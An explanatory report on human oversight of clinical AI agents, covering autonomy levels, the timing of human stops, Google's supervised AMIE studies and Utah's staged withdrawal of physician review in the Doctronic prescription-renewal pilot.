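# Human oversight and escalation for AI agents in clinical care: who can stop a system and how fast

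## What a clinical AI agent does and how a person can stop it

An AI health agent is software built on an AI model that talks with patients or staff, looks up information and takes steps in care, such as sending a message or renewing a prescription. Human oversight of an agent means that specific people are assigned to watch it and are able to correct or stop it. Whether this protects a patient depends on who those people are, how much of the system each of them can stop, and whether they can do so before the patient is harmed.

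Hospitals have long used software that only advises, such as a program that warns of a drug interaction or a model that scores a scan, and a clinician decides whether to act on the output. An agent goes further, though there is no settled view of how much further. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a system as an agent if it had at least one of four features: several steps in which one result shapes the next, calls to outside tools or databases, memory that lasts from step to step, or several modules with separate duties. A chatbot that answers a single medical question fails this test. The test is still fairly loose, since a program that searches the medical literature in a loop would pass without affecting any patient's care.

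For oversight, the more useful distinction is between suggesting an action and carrying it out. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026) gives examples of the second, in which the software posts a message in a patient's portal, submits a request for an insurer's approval or updates a medication list without its nominal supervisor approving each step.

### One request from start to finish

In a hypothetical case, a woman writes to her clinic's agent at six on a Tuesday evening to say she is running low on lisinopril, a blood pressure tablet. She has five days' supply left.

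The agent first turns her message into a task: renew this drug for this patient. In the retrieval step, it looks up her dose, last visit and recent kidney tests in the clinic's record, along with the clinic's rules for renewals. It then compares what it found with the rules and chooses one of a few options: renew, ask her a question, refuse, or pass the case to a person. Finally, it acts by sending a prescription to the pharmacy and telling her she can collect the tablets in the morning. Advisory software would only have marked her as eligible for renewal on a doctor's screen.

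Now suppose a cardiologist at another hospital cut her dose from 20 mg to 10 mg last month. The cardiologist's letter is in the clinic's record as a scanned image, which the agent's lookup does not cover. The medication list still shows 20 mg, so the agent renews the prescription at 20 mg.

A person could catch this error at several points. Under approval before action, a person must accept each output before it reaches the patient or takes effect, so a nurse sees the 20 mg prescription as a draft and can open the letter. Under live supervision, a person watches the system work and can interrupt it. A physician might follow the exchange on a second screen and step in before the agent sends anything. Under review afterwards, a person checks all or a sample of the outputs after they take effect. If staff review Tuesday's renewals on Friday and this one is in the sample, the clinic can phone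 the patient, who may have been taking the wrong dose for two days.

Escalation means passing a case from the AI to a person. The agent, the patient or another professional can start it. For example, the agent may follow a rule to send every dose mismatch to a nurse, the patient may ask to talk to somebody, or a pharmacist may call the clinic about the dose.

An override rejects or changes one output while the system keeps running. For example, the nurse corrects 20 to 10 and the agent moves on to the next request. A stop halts the system for one session, one patient or everyone. An override fixes one woman's prescription, but if the agent can't read scanned letters, every patient with an outside specialist is exposed to the same mistake. In that case, the clinic should probably stop renewals for all of those patients until someone fixes the lookup.

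The fallback state is what the system, or the care around it, reverts to when someone stops the AI or it fails. For prescription renewals, that might be the nurses' inbox, where requests went before the clinic had an agent. This fallback only works if nurses still staff the inbox. Otherwise, stopping the agent would itself cause harm by leaving people without their tablets.

### Who can stop what

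Several people and organisations may hold some power to stop an agent, and they can halt very different amounts of it. The details vary with the contract, the software and local rules, but in the renewal case the powers would look roughly like this:

| Who | What they can halt | What keeps running |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Her own conversation; she can also decline the tablets | The agent, for every other patient |
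| Pharmacist | One prescription, by refusing to dispense it | The agent, including later renewals for the same patient |
| Bedside clinician | One output, or the agent's part in one patient's care | The agent in the rest of the ward or clinic |
| Supervising physician | A live session, or all the cases under that physician's authority | Cases under other physicians |
| Hospital or clinic | The agent for one condition, one patient group or the whole site | The same product at other sites |
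| Vendor | A version or the whole product, for every customer | Prescriptions the agent has already sent |
| Regulator | Permission to operate in a state or country | The agent, until the order takes effect |

The patient and the pharmacist are best placed to spot the wrong dose, but they can stop almost nothing beyond that one prescription. The vendor could switch the agent off in every clinic but can't see which pills the patient has. So the patient or pharmacist often has to report the problem to someone with more authority before the agent is stopped more widely.

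*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework that distinguishes real-time oversight of single outputs, systemic oversight of performance across many cases, and compliance oversight, where people enforce regulations and contracts. In its radiology example, a radiologist overrides one wrong reading. A governance committee then limits the AI to certain patient groups, and a clinical lead suspends it for the affected conditions and reports the problem to the vendor.

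The person named as responsible for an agent can stop it only if they have information that shows the problem, notice it and interpret it correctly. According to Gaube and colleagues, the person then needs the permission, skill and willingness to intervene, and an intervention that is available at that moment. The researchers warn that badly designed oversight can leave people responsible for preventing harm without any real ability to prevent it. A nurse who is answerable for the agent's renewals but has no button to pause them is in that position.

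Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reported that health IT leaders, including Hasan Ahmad of Parkview Health, now want a tool's kill switch designed before launch. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems.

### The A0 to A4 scale

The more an agent may do without asking, the more a person must be able to stop. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, 2026), a viewpoint in the Journal of Medical Internet Research (JMIR), proposes five levels of autonomy. This report uses the paper's names for the levels and applies them to the blood pressure case in its examples.

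- A0, informational support: the software displays the woman's past doses and test results.
- A1, advisory decision support: it recommends a renewal, and a doctor writes the prescription.
- A2, human-confirmed execution: it prepares a prescription that is ready to send, and a nurse must authorise it.
- A3, bounded delegated action: it sends the prescription itself, within limits such as a list of permitted drugs.
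- A4, adaptive autonomous management: it manages her blood pressure over months and changes the treatment as readings come in.

A level applies to one task and action in a specific workflow, so the same product could be at A3 for renewals and A1 for new symptoms.

Liu and Liu mark two boundaries on the scale. The action-enablement boundary lies between A1 and A2. At A2, the software prepares actions that a computer can execute, but a person must give explicit, informed authorisation for each case before release. The delegation boundary lies between A2 and A3. From A3 onwards, the agent acts without anyone authorising the individual case at the time.

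The delegation boundary between A2 and A3 changes what happens when nobody acts. At A2, if the nurse goes home, the prescription stays in the queue, which may be inconvenient but prevents a wrong dose from going out. At A3, the prescription goes out unless somebody notices the problem and intervenes. Oversight at A2 therefore needs a person who reads carefully, while oversight at A3 needs a way for people to find out that there is something to review.

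Other classifications draw a similar line between advising and acting. *A six-level clinical autonomy framework for artificial intelligence in dentistry* treats its Level 3 as the step from advice to delegated execution. Utah's AI office posted a draft law in November 2026 that separates assistive systems, where a licensed provider decides before anything happens, from two classes of systems that act before a clinician reviews their actions or without any review.

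The draft is also useful for identifying approval in name only. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), review would not count as meaningful if the output goes ahead unless the clinician stops it, or if the clinician has too many outputs or too little time to judge each one. A clinic where a nurse clears three hundred renewals an hour is at A2 on paper, but in practice it has probably moved to A3 without deciding to.

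This agreement about where the line falls does not show whether crossing it is safe. Liu and Liu say that their worked examples do not establish reliability, and they ask for independent tests, including of whether different people would assign the same system to the same level. They also treat greater autonomy as optional, so a hospital might reasonably stay at A1 or A2.

### The timing condition

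A stop that comes too late is no protection. For a human response to prevent an injury, this has to hold:

time to detect + time to notify + time to answer + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

The left side adds up to the response time, which runs from the start of the problem to an effective human action. It includes the time for a person or system to detect the problem, for an alert to reach a person, and for that person to pick it up, work out what to do and do it. The right side is the time to harm, which runs from the start of the problem to the point when nobody can prevent injury any longer.

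Chemical plant engineers have used the same comparison for years. *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, treats an alarm as a chain of sensor, alarm signal, human response and the equipment that carries it out. In the low-integrity class, such a chain counts as reducing risk by at most a factor of ten, a fairly modest allowance for a trained operator with a dedicated alarm.

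*Design of a novel multifunction decision support/alerting system for in-patient acute care* describes AlertWatch, a hospital alerting system that uses an international standard's categories for how soon harm would occur. "Immediate" harm usually leaves too little time for someone to correct the problem by hand, "prompt" harm usually leaves enough, and "delayed" harm leaves more. It therefore makes little sense to rely on a person answering an alert to prevent immediate harm, however diligent the person is.

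A second invented example, with the same clinic and the same nurse on call, shows how much the right side of the inequality matters. The agent needs one minute to detect that a case is beyond its rules and one minute to page the nurse. The nurse takes eight minutes to answer, three to decide and two to act, which brings the total to 15 minutes.

In the first case, the agent also checks the pharmacy's database, finds a dose of 10 mg where the clinic's record lists 20 mg, and escalates immediately. The nurse corrects the dose by 6:15. Fifteen minutes is fast enough, and three hours would have been too, because the pharmacy doesn't open until nine the next morning and the woman has enough tablets to last until the weekend.

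In the second case, a man writes that one side of his face has dropped and he can't lift his right arm, which are classic signs of a stroke. The agent pages the same nurse, who again takes fifteen minutes to get to the message and tells him to call an ambulance. Brain tissue without blood dies minute by minute, and he still has to wait for the ambulance, the scan and the treatment. "Time to harm" is a simplification here, because there is no single deadline and some of the injury may have happened before he finished typing. But the fifteen-minute delay adds irreversible injury and has no benefit. The agent should alert the nurse, but it should also tell him to call the emergency number immediately, without waiting for the nurse to respond.

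The detection term deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets, because a clinic's promise to answer alerts within fifteen minutes doesn't cover errors that never trigger an alert. In the original version of the renewal, the agent never checked the pharmacy's database, so it reported no mismatch and nobody paged the nurse. The error lasted fifteen hours, until a pharmacist could compare the doses at nine the next morning. That might be just soon enough to keep the patient from getting the first wrong tablet, but a Friday review would be too late.

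Time to harm also depends on whether anyone can undo the action. A clinic can cancel a prescription until the patient takes the tablet. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues for placing human oversight before high-consequence or irreversible actions, where it is more useful than a nominal check at the end. Liu and Liu (2026), in *Governing Embodied AI in Clinical Care*, make a related proposal for AI that moves physical equipment, such as a device that repositions patients. They would limit its authority according to how well people can detect a failure, interrupt it, reverse or compensate for it, and contain its consequences. The system would have to be competent, but even a competent system would get less freedom if nobody could recover from its failures.

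### How far agents have got

By late 2026, AI agents were working in ordinary care, mostly under close human control. KFF's *What Should Health Care Do About AI’s Lack of Guardrails?* (2026) reports that hospitals use them for billing and scheduling, and increasingly for decisions about patients. In the American Hospital Association's *Avoiding Missteps* (2026), hospital leaders discuss ANNA, an agentic assistant at the health system WellSpan, and agree that human oversight remains essential. Utah is piloting AI prescription renewals and removing human review in stages. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January through September, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

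Some much larger figures cover AI of every kind, so they are weak evidence of how many physicians use agents that act. For example, JUCM reported that a 2026 American Medical Association survey found that 81% of physicians use AI in their professional work.

Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers in the United States between August and December 2025 for *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*. They found that systems sold as "agentic" ran under near-total human oversight, for reasons of safety, regulation and liability, and that the interviewees had no shared definition of the word. The interviews are about a year old, which is a long time in this field, and 20 people can't represent American health care. But *A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* also describes current deployments as substantially human-supervised, and finds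 no clear rule in existing frameworks for how oversight should increase with autonomy.

Supervising an agent takes work. In *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 doctors and nurses in Germany, who expected agents to relieve them of routine administration but also to require them to monitor, verify and handle exceptions. It is still hard to judge whether the relief outweighs the new work in practice. In a review published in November, Ardic (2026) found that the evidence on clinical agents still consists largely of technical validation studies, proof-of-concept systems and conceptual frameworks, with relatively few prospective evaluations in routine care.

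## The AMIE study in Boston, where a physician watched every conversation

One of those few prospective evaluations took place at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients discussed their symptoms with AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, up to five days before an urgent care appointment. A physician watched each conversation live and could stop it at any point, but no physician did so.

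AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) ran on Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 models, without extra medical training, and communicated only by text. It asked about the patient's complaint, kept a running list of possible diagnoses and asked further questions to distinguish between them. It then summarised what the patient had told it so that the patient could correct mistakes. At the end it named conditions that might explain the symptoms and, if the patient asked, next steps to raise with the doctor. It presented both as possibilities, with disclaimers.

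AMIE had no access to the patient's medical record, and its role ended with the conversation. It could harm patients only through what it said, such as by making a frightening suggestion or falsely reassuring someone who needed hospital care.

### How the supervision worked

The clinic, Healthcare Associates, is part of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and has about 40,000 patients. Each participant joined a secure video call from a laptop or desktop computer, shared their screen and typed to AMIE while one of seven board-certified internists read along. Patients knew a physician was watching, but the physician's camera and microphone stayed off during the chat.

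The supervisors' training told them to interrupt in any of four situations:

- immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant emotional distress related to the conversation with the AI
- potential for clinical harm, as the supervisor judged it from the conversation
- an explicit request from the patient to end the session

A request to stop is hard to miss, but identifying potential for clinical harm takes judgement, and two careful physicians could easily disagree about what counts.

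When the chat ended, the supervisor returned to the same call for a debrief, with instructions to answer concerns, clarify information and correct any errors or hallucinations (false statements the model made up). If a mistake had been too small to justify stopping the chat, the supervisor could still fix it while the patient was there. Study staff then sent the transcript and a summary to the clinician who would see the patient, always someone other than the supervisor.

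The protocol also included a planned pause in recruitment after the first ten patients, so that hospital staff could review all the data, including the chat transcripts, and check that the supervision was working. They changed nothing and resumed recruitment. One advantage of a planned pause over an emergency stop is that it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem first.

### What the supervisors did

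The supervisors did not stop any conversations, but three times they spoke to the patient during or at the end of the chat. One asked about symptoms to rule out a possible emergency, which the patient turned out not to have. Another explained when to seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE, which had described the patient's past surgery as upcoming.

The surgery date was an error, though probably a harmless one. The other two remarks matter more for oversight, because in each case a physician who had read the whole exchange thought something relevant to the patient's safety still needed saying. A more cautious supervisor might have counted the possible emergency as potential for clinical harm and stopped the chat. The same 100 conversations could then have had one or two stops, so the count of zero partly reflects how these seven physicians preferred to step in.

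Fourteen more people started a session but did not complete the study. Seven dropped out because of protocol deviations or technical trouble on their side, five because the system failed, and two because they turned out to meet the exclusion criteria. The five whose sessions failed still had the appointments they had already booked. That is about as good a fallback as an agent can have, and it was available because AMIE replaced none of the clinic's usual care.

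After 50 conversations, AMIE's replies slowed because the research servers were short of computing power. The team switched from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting little loss of quality. They may well be right, but the switch meant that the study tested two versions of the system on about 50 patients each.

The treating clinician was a less dependable check than the design suggests. Clinicians returned surveys for 60 of the 98 visits, and in 16 they said they had no chance to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. AMIE ran outside the clinic's record system, so staff had to store each transcript securely and email it. Some clinicians who returned no survey may have read theirs, but the surveys confirm this for only 44 of the 98 patients.

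Five of the seven supervisors gave interviews. Most of the difficulties they described came at the start, when they had to help patients with passwords, microphone permissions and screen sharing. After that they mainly observed. Conversations with older patients often ran long because these patients typed slowly and had long lists of medicines. The supervisors thought AMIE performed at about the level of a resident, a doctor still in specialist training, but they worried about how it would triage urgent cases and whether it might worsen health anxiety.

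Brodeur and colleagues call this form of oversight resource-intensive, though their results don't include the minutes a supervisor spent on each patient. Seven physicians watched 100 conversations, an average of about 14 each. That is probably too few for boredom to set in, but a physician who had watched a thousand uneventful chats might read the next one less closely.

### What zero stops in 100 can show

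Seeing no stops in 100 conversations is compatible with a true stop rate above zero. If every conversation has the same chance *p* of leading to a stop, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in 100 is (1 − *p*)^100. That chance is about 37% if the true rate is 1%, and a little under 5% if it is 3%.

The usual way to set an upper limit is to find the rate at which the clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

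(1 − *p*)^100 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.0295

The true rate of stops could therefore be as high as about 3%, with 95% confidence. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing three by the number of cases. For the roughly 50 conversations on Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, the limit is nearly 6%.

The clinic scheduled 1,452 urgent care visits during the study period. If AMIE had talked to all of those patients and supervisors had stopped three per cent of the conversations, they would have stopped about 43. Lowering the limit from three per cent to one in a thousand would take roughly 3,000 consecutive conversations without a stop.

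If one conversation in ten had called for a stop that the supervisors would have made, the chance of no stops in 100 conversations would have been about one in 38,000, so the result effectively rules out a rate that high. Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam (2026) treat the absence of stops as evidence of conversational safety in *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study*, Google's own account of the work. It is some evidence of safety for patients like these, but they acknowledge that the study had no comparison group. Google's parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study.

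But the 3% limit applies to stops, and a stop requires both a dangerous conversation and a supervisor who recognises the danger. Physicians who check AI output do miss errors, and nobody planted errors in the Boston study to measure how many these supervisors would catch. If they recognised only half of the dangerous conversations, a true danger rate of nearly 6% would still fit the data. Because nobody stopped a chat, the study also could not measure how long a stop would take.

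Live supervision protects against conversations that look wrong, but the supervisors also had no way to see some errors, because a mistaken diagnosis can look sensible. Eight weeks after the visits, three internists reviewed the patients' charts to establish a final diagnosis. AMIE's list had included that diagnosis, or a very close one, in 88 of 98 cases, and its first suggestion had been right in 55. During the conversation, a supervisor had no lab result or scan to show that the right answer was missing. Most of these misses probably did little damage, since AMIE had presented its list as tentative and a clinician saw the patient within days.

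The choice of patients limits the result more than the arithmetic does. Patients reached AMIE only after the clinic's triage staff had decided they didn't need emergency care, so the man with the drooping face from the earlier example would not have entered the study. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's ability to handle emergencies with real patients remains unstudied, because no participant needed to go to an emergency department.

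The researchers also left out anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health, because earlier simulations hadn't tested AMIE on psychiatric problems. This removed many of the patients most likely to meet one of the four stop criteria, concern about harm to self or others. The researchers also excluded patients who were known to be pregnant or who had only a phone. The volunteers were younger than the clinic's usual urgent care patients, more than half of whom were over 60.

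Despite careful screening, two of the 114 people turned out during the conversation to meet the exclusion criteria, one because of pregnancy and one because of mental health. Both had given the clinic a reason for their visit that differed from what they wanted to discuss. That is a small number, but it is a warning to any clinic that plans to keep an agent safe by giving it only suitable patients, because some will bring up an unsuitable problem once they are already talking to the agent.

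Being watched may have changed the patients' behaviour too. Patients who know that a physician is reading are less likely to argue with the chatbot or repeat claims from the internet, which can make a model's answers less safe.

A larger trial could reduce these limitations. Schaekermann and Chen (2026) announced a study with the company Included Health in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. The study is under way, according to Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*.

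### A simulation in which AMIE held back its advice

Google had already tested another arrangement, using actors in place of patients. In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) built a version of AMIE that could ask questions but could not give individual advice, which they defined as a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to the patient. This is approval before action, applied to the advice patients normally want from a doctor.

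The conversation ended without a diagnosis. When an actor asked whether the problem could be something serious like cancer, AMIE replied that it couldn't discuss specific possibilities. A second AI component checked each reply before it was sent and could rewrite it up to three times to remove advice. After the conversation, AMIE wrote a structured medical note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafted a message to the patient.

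An experienced primary care physician later opened the case on a screen that showed the transcript, the note and the draft message. The physician could edit the note and the message, then send the message or ask for a follow-up consultation. The patient received no diagnosis or plan until the physician did one or the other.

The actors played each of the 60 scenarios three times, once with AMIE, once with a primary care doctor early in independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each human group had 20 clinicians, who worked under the same ban on advice as AMIE. Twenty overseeing physicians reviewed the cases without knowing who had done the interview, and 19 other physicians rated the results.

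AMIE kept to the ban in 90% of conversations, compared with 92% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 72% for the doctors. It also asked about 64% of the warning symptoms on the scenarios' checklists, compared with 40% and 52% for the two human groups. According to an automated comparison, its first diagnosis matched the scenario's answer in 82% of cases, against 53% for the doctors and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

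These comparisons favor AMIE somewhat, because doctors rarely interview patients by text and almost never have to hide what they think, and nobody had trained the participants to do this. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the figures as a measure of how clinicians perform in ordinary practice.

The overseeing physicians accepted AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of scenarios. Independent raters judged that the physicians' edits improved the diagnosis in about 4 of the 60 AMIE cases and made it worse in 13. In 43% of the AMIE cases, the raters thought the physician had not edited the message to the patient appropriately.

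There are fairly innocent explanations for this. AMIE's drafts started out better than the human ones, so edits were less likely to improve them and more likely to make them worse. The raters and the overseers may have disagreed, and many edits only shortened a long note. In the researchers' qualitative review, the overseeing physicians consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up. So the simulation gives some reason to think that approval catches invented facts, but little reason to think that it improves a diagnosis. A physician's signature on AMIE's message guarantees only that someone had the chance to object.

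Reviewing an AMIE case took physicians about 60% as long as a full text consultation had in an earlier AMIE study. This is a rough guide, because the paper gives a proportion, not minutes, and compares two separate studies. Physicians took slightly longer to review AMIE's cases than the human clinicians' cases, probably because AMIE wrote longer notes. In interviews, physicians described the editing as mentally demanding.

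### Speed, cost and what the physician can prevent

| | Live supervision in Boston | Approval in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Reaches the patient without approval | Everything AMIE writes, including possible diagnoses | AMIE's questions and its summary of the history |
| When the physician reads it | As it appears on the screen | After the conversation has ended |
| If the physician does nothing | The conversation continues | The patient gets no diagnosis or plan |
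| Physician time | The whole conversation, plus set-up and debrief | About 60% of a text consultation |
| Evidence | 100 real patients, screened for emergencies | Actors in 60 scenarios |

Live supervision is faster because the person who can act is already reading, which removes almost all of the time to notify and the time to answer. The supervisor only has to detect the problem, decide and switch on a microphone. But the patient reads AMIE's words at the same moment as the supervisor, so the supervisor can't keep a bad sentence from reaching the patient. A quick supervisor can correct it before the patient acts on it, which should be enough in most cases.

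Requiring a physician's approval keeps a bad sentence from reaching the patient, provided the physician recognises it as bad. Its weakness is the delay when a patient needs help immediately. In one scenario, a woman with a probable stomach ulcer mentioned only at the end, without AMIE having asked, that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, which can be a sign of internal bleeding. A physician watching live could have noticed this within seconds, whereas one who reviews cases later learns of it on opening the file. The overseeing physicians seem to have felt this limit, because they asked for ways to call a patient directly or send an ambulance. Their screen offered only a message or a follow-up.

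The saving in physician time also depends on letting patients wait. Suppose a text consultation takes 20 minutes, so a review takes 12, and ten patients finish talking to AMIE at six in the evening. One physician can review all ten cases, but the last patient gets an answer at eight. Live supervision would require ten physicians if all ten patients wanted to talk at once. The simulation measured the time physicians spent on a case but not the time patients waited for a review, which could easily be the longest part of the response time in a busy clinic.

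In the simulation, the physician's review could replace a consultation. In Boston, the patient still went to the appointment, so the supervisor's time was added to the clinician's. Better-prepared visits may have offset some of that time, since clinicians who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 surveys. Having a second physician watch every conversation is reasonable in a first safety study, but it would be hard to justify permanently in a clinic with a shortage of physicians.

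Vedadi and colleagues describe an arrangement in between. The telehealth company Alan assigns a general practitioner to every conversation with its chat agent, Mo. The practitioner has to rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit it or take over. One doctor can presumably follow several chats this way, but the delay, though harmless for a rash, would be far too long for a stroke. Alan excludes high-risk conversations from the service, so Mo, like AMIE in Boston, relies on a person or system to sort patients correctly beforehand.

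## AI prescription renewals in Utah, where review is withdrawn in stages

In both AMIE studies, a physician read every case. Utah plans to reduce physician review in stages. Under the state's agreement with the telehealth company Doctronic, an AI agent renews prescriptions. A physician first approves each renewal before it goes out, later checks each one after it goes out, and finally checks only a sample. On the A0 to A4 scale, the agent starts at A2 and ends at A3.

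Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. But its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, part of the state's Department of Commerce, can suspend such a rule for one company for a limited time to find out whether the rule should change. This is usually called a regulatory sandbox. *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* sets the terms for Doctronic. The office, the state's licensing division and Doctronic signed the agreement in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title, and the service opened in January 2026.

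The agent may only issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals of prescriptions that a clinician has already written. It can't start a drug or change a dose. The initial list of permitted drugs had about 190 entries, including blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners, but no controlled substances.

### One renewal from request to pharmacy

Suppose the woman running low on lisinopril takes her request to Doctronic instead of her clinic. Lisinopril is on the list, so her renewal would go through six steps.

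1. Identity check. She creates an account and proves who she is through an outside verification company. Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) describes her side of it: she confirms that she is in Utah, picks a pharmacy, uploads her ID and a selfie, and pays $4.
2. Photo of the label. She photographs her pill bottle or an old label, and the software reads the name, drug and dose. If it can't identify her or read the label, she gets an email address for technical support. The case does not go to a physician.
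3. Lookup. Doctronic queries Surescripts, a national network of pharmacy records. If a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule turns up, the system must send the case to a provider licensed in Utah.
4. Medical questions. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests she should have had.
5. Decision. The AI compares her answers with clinical guidelines. It must send the case to a physician if the case is too complex, the information conflicts, or she may have a complication from the drug. Otherwise it recommends the renewal.
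6. Pharmacy. The prescription arrives with a notice that an AI system produced it. A pharmacist with doubts can send it to a Doctronic physician through a direct line.

The patient can ask for a physician at any point. The system and the pharmacist can also escalate a case, but the pharmacist sees it only after the AI has decided. The doctor who first prescribed the drug may know the most about it, but the agreement includes no step for informing that doctor.

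In the earlier example, a cardiologist had cut the woman's dose from 20 mg to 10 mg. If the cardiologist sent a new 10 mg prescription to a pharmacy, the Surescripts lookup should find it and a physician should get the case. If the cardiologist told her to cut her 20 mg tablets in half, there would be no new prescription to find, and only her own answers could stop the system from renewing the old dose.

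The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) says that Surescripts records filled prescriptions but doesn't reliably include lab results, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses or a specialist's note that a drug should stop. The memorandum acknowledges that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats. It still advises against requiring access to a patient's full record. Instead, it proposes that Doctronic should recommend sharing the record or booking a free telehealth visit, and should write down the reason if the patient declines.

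They defend this partly by pointing to how poor the alternative is. Covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already dispense an emergency refill from their own records. Requiring a record would also shut out many people without a regular doctor, who make up 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. These points are reasonable, but their other argument in the memo is weaker. They assume the drug list already excludes medicines that need routine lab monitoring, but it includes metformin, levothyroxine and lisinopril, and doctors normally monitor patients on all three with blood tests.

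### The three phases

| | Patients, as signed | What physicians review | If nobody reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase one | The first 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | The prescription waits |
| Phase two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards | The patient takes the tablets |
| Phase three | Everyone after that | 5 to 10% of renewals, once a month | The patient takes the tablets |

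The largest change comes between phases one and two, when a physician can no longer stop a bad prescription before it goes out. Phase three removes most of the remaining checks.

The parties have since changed how the pilot moves from phase one to phase two. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medicines now advances separately, after 250 filled prescriptions in that group, and only with the office's approval. This is safer than a single total for all medicines. Under a single total, the agent could have started renewing blood thinners without advance approval after physicians had reviewed only a handful of blood thinner renewals, because most of the 250 could have been for blood pressure and cholesterol. If the groups match the drug list's classes, of which there are at least nine, physicians will approve at least 2,250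 prescriptions in advance before every group reaches phase two.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes phase two as a check of 10% of cases, but the signed agreement requires physicians to review every decision. It would help if the office publicly resolved this discrepancy before phase two starts.

A physician's name stays on every prescription in all three phases, but by phase three that physician will never have seen most of the renewals issued in their name. The agreement shields these physicians from state discipline when they did nothing except serve as the named prescriber. That seems fair to them, but it also means that the name on a renewal is not evidence that anyone reviewed it.

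### What the agreement leaves out

The agreement lists what Doctronic has to measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI and how often pharmacists escalate, but it sets no thresholds. It doesn't specify what rate of physician agreement would qualify the pilot for phase two or return it to phase one.

It also sets no response time for escalations. Urgent cases are to get "immediate physician attention", without a limit in minutes, and ordinary cases have no deadline. In its FAQ, the office promises patients in any active pilot that they can request a free consultation with a physician at any hour, but it sets no deadline for the response.

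The agreement has a rule for when a Surescripts query finds a newer prescription, but not for when the query times out or comes back empty. The cautious choice would be to send these cases to a physician. A less careful design could treat an empty result as a sign that nothing has changed. Even a working query can miss prescriptions, since the database reaches only about 95% of pharmacies, according to the company.

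The other missing case is an absent physician. In phase one, the wait could leave a patient who took their last tablet that morning without medicine. From phase two onwards, only patients the system has escalated as needing a doctor would have to wait.

Doctronic may well have internal rules on all of this, but it can change them without telling anyone. Practice also doesn't always follow the public agreement. The agreement promises free identity checks, but Medical Economics (2026) reported that the company charges $4 per renewal, which it says covers identity verification and retrieving records.

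Utah's newer pilots have stricter terms. According to the office's FAQ, when a system starts new treatments, such as by prescribing acne creams, two independent physicians approve every prescription in the first stage. Physicians can review prescriptions afterwards rather than in advance only once they and the AI agree at least 95% of the time and the AI has missed no hard stops. The company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the system then returns immediately to full physician review. Doctronic must also report harm it learns of, but its agreement sets no deadline.

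### Who can end the pilot

The office or Doctronic may end the agreement at any time and for any reason. An email is enough notice, and Doctronic loses its legal protection when it receives one. In principle, the office could therefore stop the whole service quickly, perhaps within minutes of deciding to. Doctronic would still have to switch the software off, and ending the agreement would not recall prescriptions that pharmacies already had.

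The office can act quickly, but it could take several weeks to learn that there is a reason to stop the system. Its regular source of information is a monthly report that Doctronic writes, though patients and pharmacists can also complain to the office directly.

The office can also make smaller changes, such as removing a drug. On 6 May 2026, it recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, after members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards objected to it in public. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press story, reported on 6 July that the drug had been removed. The change therefore took two months at most, and physicians approved every renewal in the meantime.

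The state's medical board cannot do any of this. On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that every refill requires a fresh clinical judgement about dose, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on the wrong treatment for months or years. They also objected to learning of the pilot only after it had launched.

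The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the heads of the AI office and the licensing division answered that a physician was approving every renewal, so the pilot already met the standard of care. They added that several medical professionals had reviewed it before launch, that the board's role is advisory, and that the AI office keeps "absolute authority to modify or cancel the pilot". They also objected that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. A month later, the board unanimously ratified the letter in a public meeting, according to the Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026).

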